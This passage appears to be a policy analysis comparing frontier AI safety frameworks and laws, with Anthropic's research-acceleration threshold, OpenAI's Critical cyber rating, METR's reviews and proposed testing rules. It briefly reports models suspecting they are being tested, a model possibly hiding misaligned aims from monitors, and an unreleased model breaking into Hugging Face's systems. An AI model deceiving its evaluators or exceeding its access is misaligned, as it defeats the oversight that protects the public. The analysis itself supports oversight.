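| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Public models, and internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones | Frontier models and agents it plans to release | Frontier models |
| Measure | Tests and written arguments; for AI research, also the pace of progress | Automated tests and expert assessment | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
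| Pass mark | Twice the earlier pace for AI research; otherwise a description | A description of each level | A description of each level |
| Evidence | Risk reports, with redactions, and system cards | System cards | Model cards and safety reports |
| Examiner | Company staff, and an outside reviewer in some cases | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Company staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
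| Consequence | Planned safeguards; delay only in a few scenarios | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt until a safeguard standard exists | No wide release without an approved safety case |

The quotation about outsiders comes from Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard. It also calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

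Frontier safety frameworks are much better than UNESCO's impact assessment in what they check and how they measure it. A city completing UNESCO's assessment can answer yes to whether anyone tested its chatbot, even if the chatbot failed. A frontier developer can run the same test on each new model and see whether a dangerous ability is growing. Anthropic also has to report on some models it uses only inside the company, which a questionnaire for buyers would not cover. Its reporting schedule requires repeat assessments, whereas UNESCO lets the project team choose how often to reassess.

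Anthropic's pass marks have become less exact. In October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. It also dropped two numbers from its testing method: a minimum share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

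A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones in January may be too easy for every model by June. But an argument about a model's risks is harder to check than a test score, and Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from any test.

The consequences have become weaker too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

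Anthropic may be right about what its rivals would do, but a company that expects its rivals to continue now has a reason to continue too, whatever its tests show. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and it doesn't. The first promise is unlikely to apply while several companies release models of similar strength, and the second is useful mainly as an offer to competitors.

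### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

If AI makes AI research much faster, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at either a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' progress at the previous pace in one year.

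Doubling the pace of progress more than doubles a year's improvement, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

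This is the most exact threshold in the three frameworks, with a measure and a number. METR examined the same question in unusual depth, so the verdict on it should have been the easiest to predict. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

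METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

The choice of analysis matters even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so the condition about automation looks easier to satisfy than the one about doubling.

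An outsider with these figures could have defended either verdict. Anthropic's policy lets it base a verdict on what it will "observe or expect", and the company said that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It didn't rely on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

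There is a good argument for counting expectations, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. In an October filing, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Since either observation or expectation is enough for a warning, forecasts can bring the warning forward but can't be used to postpone it.

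Outside readers can't check the forecasts. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that forecasts for future models were among the material they couldn't share. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate worry, particularly for a threshold about acceleration, but the redactions leave readers with little more than a verdict.

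In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that it seemed plausible the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

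The public sentence accurately described the central estimate but didn't show how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it, so the disagreement was about how much doubt to report.

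Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of how its models behave.

The policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. In November the company said it had met the threshold but did not name a model that had crossed it, so it is unclear whether the determination triggers the requirement. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

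Anthropic had also revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and wrote in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the company made the change four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. Unlike a project team using UNESCO's stopping rule, Anthropic has to publish each change and record it in a log.

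### OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It based this on internal tests and expert assessments from the previous few days.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The framework provides no test or score for either criterion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls even the lower cyber threshold vague and finds it very unclear what level of assurance from safeguards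 would be enough.

The company applied the rule cautiously by declaring that it "cannot rule out" the ability and acting before it had proof. An outsider couldn't have predicted the announcement because the tests were internal and only days old.

Even with the test results, an outsider would have had to interpret the rule, because OpenAI doesn't define a well-protected target. Suppose that a model broke into a simulated company network that had up-to-date software but nobody watching it. One reader could count the network as well protected because its software was up to date, while another could say it wasn't because it had no active defenders.

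The framework is clearer about consequences. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Its actual response was narrower. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and tightened its control over what models in testing could reach. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

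Pausing the largest run is serious and expensive, but it isn't clearly a halt to development. OpenAI could argue that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level at that point, so the full rule didn't yet apply. It has since released Astra. It is unclear whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before the release, or whether the old framework or its replacement governed it. Outsiders therefore can't check the rating or whether OpenAI followed the rule that the rating was supposed to trigger.

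Rewriting the rules at this moment was awkward but may have been necessary. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the Critical safeguards for later, which was reasonable while no model was close to needing them. When a model came close, the company had to write the standard while deciding what to do with the model, at the time when its commercial interest in releasing Astra was strongest.

### Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons

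In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which the company offers to the public with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached it.

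The higher threshold is about new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and could then complete every step from designing a weapon to releasing it. Anthropic clarifies several of these terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline is what the team could have done using, for example, the best AI models of 2023. The damage has to be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

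These details are much better than a phrase like "serious biological risk", because two experts who disagree about a model can identify the step in dispute. But they don't provide a measure. Nobody can run the full test, which would mean asking a team to build and release a pandemic weapon. Testers must use substitutes, such as written problems, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless organisms. The policy doesn't specify which substitutes count or what result would show that a model could replace the specialist.

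The rule's wording would let assessors disagree about a model that helped a team complete nine of ten stages in such an exercise but failed at the last. One assessor might conclude that the model can't replace the specialist because the team would still need one, while another might say that an ordinary PhD graduate could manage the remaining stage.

An outsider could still have guessed the verdict, because the threshold is high and a company that has just released a model is unlikely to announce that the model crosses it. In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt matters more than his agreement, because if the results would look much the same shortly before such a jump, passing the tests is weak evidence about the next model.

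Crossing the threshold would have had modest consequences. Anthropic would have extended its existing level of protection to more kinds of use and shared the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or steal the model. Because crossing the threshold wouldn't stop a release, Anthropic has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed it, but the admission would also protect the public less than the word "threshold" suggests.

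### What METR saw and readers could not

METR's reviews are the nearest thing these frameworks have to New York's comptroller, though METR works with the company's permission. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and thought the cited results provided little information about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

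The second review, from October, covered misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. The rating rests more on a chain of written claims than on any one score. For instance, Anthropic argues that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its test results.

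Anthropic describes each of these lines of evidence, taken separately, as making the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they are reasonably independent. A model good at hiding its aims could have misled the company both in earlier versions and in the current tests, and two of the arguments would then fail together. Anthropic lists several such limits, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. It also published Claude's review of the assessment, which is an interesting experiment but hardly an outside check, since Anthropic makes Claude.

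Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as their best guess. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the rating could become wrong as soon as the models improve, even if no safeguard fails.

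Redaction also affected this conclusion. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, since examples of missed behaviour can show an attacker what to copy. But readers of the public version could follow the argument that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour without seeing the cases that counted against it.

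Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers who see only published reviews can't tell how often companies use such a veto.

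When Anthropic's policy requires outside review, its rules are stricter on paper than Canada's directive, which lets a department choose and pay its own peer reviewer. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. They see almost the whole report, judge whether the redactions are fair, and may criticize the company in public as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But if they find the report inadequate, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still release the model after reading the criticism.

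### What the law adds

Two sets of public rules now require large developers to have a framework. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally.

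For each new frontier model, the company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It has to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

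The law makes a company's voluntary promises binding. The company has to describe how it uses thresholds, but the state doesn't set them. A vague threshold is easier to comply with than an exact one, because violations are harder to prove. The penalty for breaking a published promise could therefore discourage companies from making precise ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about measurement. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Those duties are separate from the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and to decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. It must also explain its decision to release each model in a report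 to the European AI Office. Developers normally need an independent outside evaluation too, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

The AI Office can check more than the public can because it can ask for evidence that a company won't publish. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office could check a developer properly without outsiders ever seeing it. It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet rejected a developer's report, or whether it accepts a tier described in words as measurable.

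Both sets of rules also leave companies some choice about which document is covered. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. This document is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though the two overlap. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

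Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over Anthropic's decision to keep its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized the framework as weaker than the policy, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company needed a separate document for flexibility. His position is understandable, since the policy has changed four times since February and a company that could be fined for every ambitious goal would probably set fewer of them. But the separation means that the thresholds people debate may be in a document that a court would not enforce. If Anthropic released a model without the safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, California would first have to show that the compliance framework required them too.

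## What would the lessons change in a frontier safety framework?

A framework that applied these lessons would commit the developer to specific results and let someone outside the company judge them. Frontier developers already run tests that UNESCO's tools don't require, so most of the changes concern when the company sets the pass mark, who sees the evidence, and what happens after a failure.

### Five drafting rules

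The places where UNESCO's principles failed to become requirements suggest five rules. Most of the evidence shows what goes wrong without these rules, and much less of it shows that following them makes anyone safer.

| Rule | What can happen without it | Source of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require a result as well as a procedure | A city can truthfully report that it tested a chatbot that failed the test | The assessments and binding checks, since Canada also requires tests without a minimum accuracy |
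| Define terms and pass marks before testing | Two teams can rate the same harm differently, and employers can decide that a rule doesn't cover them | The assessments and New York's law for definitions; only analogy for pass marks |
| Give an outside examiner access to the evidence | New York's agency found one breach where the comptroller found 17 potential ones | Binding checks |
| Attach a consequence with a date | A team can report a severe harm and move on to the next question | The assessments for the need; Chile and the European Union show that dates slip |
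| Repeat the check when the model changes | A project team chooses its own interval | The assessments for the need; only analogy for the trigger |

The lesson about outside examiners has the best evidence, because New York's two reviews covered the same companies. It also transfers easily to frontier safety frameworks, since METR has already found weaknesses in Anthropic's reports that readers of the public versions couldn't see.

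Pass marks have the weakest direct support. None of the four governments set a general pass mark for AI, so nobody can compare checks with and without one. The argument for pass marks comes from fields such as car inspection, and from the trouble that vague thresholds have already caused at OpenAI and Anthropic.

New York requires an audit every year, which would be too slow for a product that changes every few months. A developer can also make a product less safe without training a new model, for instance by loosening a filter. Any change that could affect the result of a check should therefore trigger a new one.

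### One commitment, rewritten

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level for biological weapons needs sufficient safeguards before release. Other developers make similar promises. The commitment identifies what must be checked and what depends on the result, but it provides no way to tell whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The version below has all six parts. The numbers are only illustrative, and biosecurity specialists would have to choose the real ones.

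| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Object | The exact product that customers will use, including the model, its filters and the company's rules for closing accounts |
| Measure | How many of 4,750 dangerous requests get an answer that would significantly help someone make a weapon, and how many of 60 test accounts stay open after 20 such requests |
| Pass mark | At most one such answer, and no open accounts |
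| Evidence | Every request and answer, the company's logs, and a grading guide that the examiner fixes 30 days before the test |
| Examiner | An outside body that a public agency picks at random from an approved list. It draws the requests from a secret collection, and two specialists grade each answer |
| Consequence | No release until the product passes a fresh test. If a released product fails, the company switches off the affected kind of answer within 24 hours, and the examiner tells the agency within 72 hours |

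The examiner would repeat the test before every release, after any change to the safeguards, and at least every 90 days.

The pass mark of one answer in 4,750 corresponds to a chosen failure rate of one in 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as for the ministry's letters. These are the approximate numbers of requests an examiner needs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the chosen limit:

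| Failure rate to rule out | If no failures are allowed | If one failure is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

The larger sample is worth the extra grading time. A product that fails on one request in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail the test about 26% of the time if the test used 3,000 requests and allowed no failures. That falls to about 8% with 4,750 requests and one failure allowed. At two minutes per grading, the larger sample would take the two specialists about 320 hours between them.

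At a rate of one dangerous answer per 1,000 requests, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the company closed the account after 20 requests, the chance would fall to 2%. This is why the check also covers accounts. If the company closes all 60 accounts in time, the examiner can be 95% confident that the company would miss fewer than one such account in 20.

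Several dangers would remain:

- **Skilled attackers.** The calculation treats requests as random draws, but a determined attacker looks for one weakness and keeps using it. Expert testers should therefore also spend a fixed number of weeks looking for weaknesses. If they find none, that is reassuring, but no formula turns it into a failure rate.
- **Theft.** Someone who steals the model can run it without the company's filters.
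- **Practical value.** Specialists would be grading text, which may not show how much an answer would help in a laboratory.
- **Classification.** The commitment applies only to a model that OpenAI has placed at High. A company that rates the model lower avoids the check, much as a New York employer can decide that its software isn't covered. Letting the examiner decide, or testing every frontier model, would close this gap.

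### How far does the comparison with countries hold?

A developer controls the system it is testing in a way that a government doesn't control a country. This makes the rules easier to apply in some respects, because a developer can repeat a test or delay a release.

But control also makes the test easier to game. A developer that knew the 4,750 requests could train its model to refuse exactly those, and passing would mean very little. A model that refused every question about biology would also pass, but it would be useless to doctors and students.

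Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This can happen even if the company is honest, because engineers who see the same score every week will fix whatever lowers it and leave other problems for later.

The measure would be harder to game if the examiner kept the requests secret and replaced them after each test. A second measure that gets worse when a company games the first would also help, such as requiring useful answers to at least 950 of 1,000 ordinary biology questions. A company can't easily challenge a result if it can't see the requests, so it should be able to ask for a second examiner.

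A measure that is easy to verify can be only loosely related to the danger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor to verify the figures. They model a 15% cap on the share used to make AI more capable, which is 64% in their example disclosure. The cap has the advantage that an auditor could check it without judging any model. But a company could relabel some of its research, and staying under 15% wouldn't show that the next model was safe. Larsen and Dean present the cap as a way to gain about a year, which they think is probably not enough.

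Speed is a more serious problem for the comparison. A country's data protection law may last for decades, while Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. For safeguards, the framework could keep the tolerated failure rate fixed and let specialists write new test requests for each model.

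This wouldn't work as well for capability thresholds, because new models quickly outgrow a fixed test. The company could instead register the test and the pass mark with the examiner a month before each evaluation, and publish any later change. That would let it adopt better tests without choosing the threshold after seeing the result. Even a good test needs some follow-up after release because, as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* points out, behaviour in controlled evaluations doesn't always predict behaviour in use.

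Some evidence also has to stay secret, because a list of the requests that got dangerous answers would help an attacker. Publishing the number of requests, the number of failures and the examiner's name would not help an attacker, and it would be enough for a reader to see whether the product had passed.

Written risk reports are harder to check. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a June proposal for legislation, suggests that a reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as a reader of the unredacted version. An outside examiner with both versions could judge whether a report meets this standard. The examples that Anthropic redacted from its August report mattered more for its claims about monitoring than for its overall risk rating, so the standard should probably also cover a report's main supporting claims.

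### A list of checks or a safety case?

The main alternative to fixed checks is a safety case, like the one Google DeepMind requires before a wide release. Experts judge the developer's whole argument and its evidence instead of a list of results. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil have long relied on safety cases.

The best reason to prefer a safety case is that nobody can list every danger in advance. A fixed list only makes a company deal with the dangers on it, while a safety case requires the company to explain why the system is safe and lets a reviewer object to anything it overlooked. Reviewers can also accept a conclusion but reject the reasons for it, which a pass or fail result could not convey. METR's reviewers took this position on Anthropic's misalignment rating.

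Westover (2026) argues against making safety cases the main way to slow AI development in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the proposal he criticizes, a company that can't satisfy outside auditors must halt development until it addresses their concerns. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. The proposal also does nothing about discoveries stolen from a company with poor security, even if the company never releases a dangerous model.

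Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with the auditors' approval. This is most worrying for misalignment, because a model might hide what the auditors are looking for. It is less of a problem for safeguards against misuse, because auditors can count how often the safeguards fail.

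Fixed checks withstand that kind of pressure better. If a company's product gives two dangerous answers in 4,750, the company can't argue that it gave only one, and a journalist with no training in biology can see that the product failed.

The two approaches work best together. A safety case for releasing a model that could help with biological weapons might rest on four claims:

| Claim | How to settle it |
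| --- | --- |
| The product almost never gives dangerous help | The test with 4,750 requests |
| The company quickly closes accounts that keep asking | The test with 60 accounts |
| Outsiders and rogue employees are unlikely to steal the model | Attempted break-ins by security specialists, then expert judgement |
| Any help that does get through adds little to what people can already find | Expert judgement |

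Reviewers should reject the case if it fails either test, but passing both should never be enough for approval. The company then can't use arguments to override a failed test, and reviewers can still stop a release because of something the tests didn't cover. Reviewers might give the two numbers more weight than the claims that are harder to measure, but requiring a written verdict on each claim would at least make this visible.

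### Who could carry out the checks?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. It also warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build. The proposals differ most on who chooses the assessor and who can act on the result.

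Anthropic alone has produced three versions in six months. It published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June and then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft. In late November, the company's chief executive outlined five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

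| | June framework | Draft bill published in October | Amodei's November plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examiner | An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer; licensing is one option | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Government agencies or organizations they license, and evaluators embedded in the company |
| Threshold for blocking a model | A "significant risk" of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
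| Who can block it | An agency, directly or through a court | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Stronger state laws | Remain unless Congress passes an equally strong law | Mostly overridden for frontier AI | Remain in most areas |

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

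In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on AI that automates research.

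Other critics focused on incentives. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from failing to block it.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because officials with the power to block models could use it against a company they dislike. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said the draft was never a complete list of what Anthropic wanted. Cimino also promised to revise the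 wording on state laws.

The numbers in the draft's threshold cover only the size of the harm, although they make it look like the most exact of the three. If experts thought a model had a 1% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected deaths would be 10,000, far more than 50. Yet a judge could easily decide that a 1% chance some time in the next few years isn't "imminent". A usable threshold would also need a probability and a time period, and experts would struggle to estimate either.

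UNESCO's tools have the same weakness, and Anthropic isn't the only company with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy proposal specified how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who should carry out assessments.

The June framework has the best idea for choosing evaluators. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous evaluator, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The draft bill forbids payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator paid by the developer may still hope for another contract next year. Pooled funding would remove that motive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body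 to accredit and fund evaluators.

An independent examiner still needs someone with the power to act on the findings. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. The November plan partly addresses this objection because it would let the government block releases, training and internal use.

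Amodei also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Embedded evaluators could confirm when each wait began and ended, but somebody would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities".

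A longer delay isn't necessarily more useful. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60–90 day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait, if it stayed in place, would postpone it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates come from his organization's forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they show why a framework should explain the purpose of each number it sets.

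Passing the check shouldn't give a company legal immunity, whichever examiner Congress chooses, because an immune company would have little reason to look for anything the test had missed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing that complying with AI law should not shield a company from liability.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI. But a Columbia University professor expects the Trump administration to veto any such law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

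### What can countries without a testing institute do?

Most countries will never host a frontier developer, and many have no public body that can test a model. They can't order a company in California to hand over its records. But according to UNIN, the UN scientific panel's November 2026 brief found that building frontier models is not the only route to AI capacity. The brief includes the ability to evaluate AI systems in that capacity, and its examples include national training programmes, shared computing and language resources that countries developed themselves.

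A test in a local language is probably the best place to start, because a foreign developer is likely to have done it badly or not at all. Suppose Senegal wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Wolof. Native speakers could write 300 harmful requests in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each, and send them to the chatbot in both Wolof and French. If it answered three of them in French and 45 in Wolof, the government would have good evidence that the safeguards are weaker in Wolof, without needing access to the model's internals.

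Requests for help with fraud would suit this test better than requests about biological weapons. Few countries have the specialists to write and grade requests about biological weapons, and a list of them would be dangerous if it leaked. A large gap on the fraud requests would be a reason to suspect that other safeguards are weaker in Wolof too.

The government could then refuse to buy the chatbot, or make payment depend on a better result. A small customer has little influence over a large developer, so neighbouring countries that share a language could pool their testers and negotiate together. They could also send their results to regulators with more power, such as the European AI Office.

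For the most severe risks, these countries will still depend on tests done elsewhere. They can ask for the published results before buying a product, and prepare for failures that nobody catches. The guide for policymakers described in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* recommends preparing for such failures when probabilities are unknown, by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread. A health ministry or a central bank can work on both without testing a model.

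UNESCO could support this work by also asking in the readiness assessment which public body tested an AI system in one of the country's languages during the past year, how many requests it sent, and how many of the answers were unsafe.
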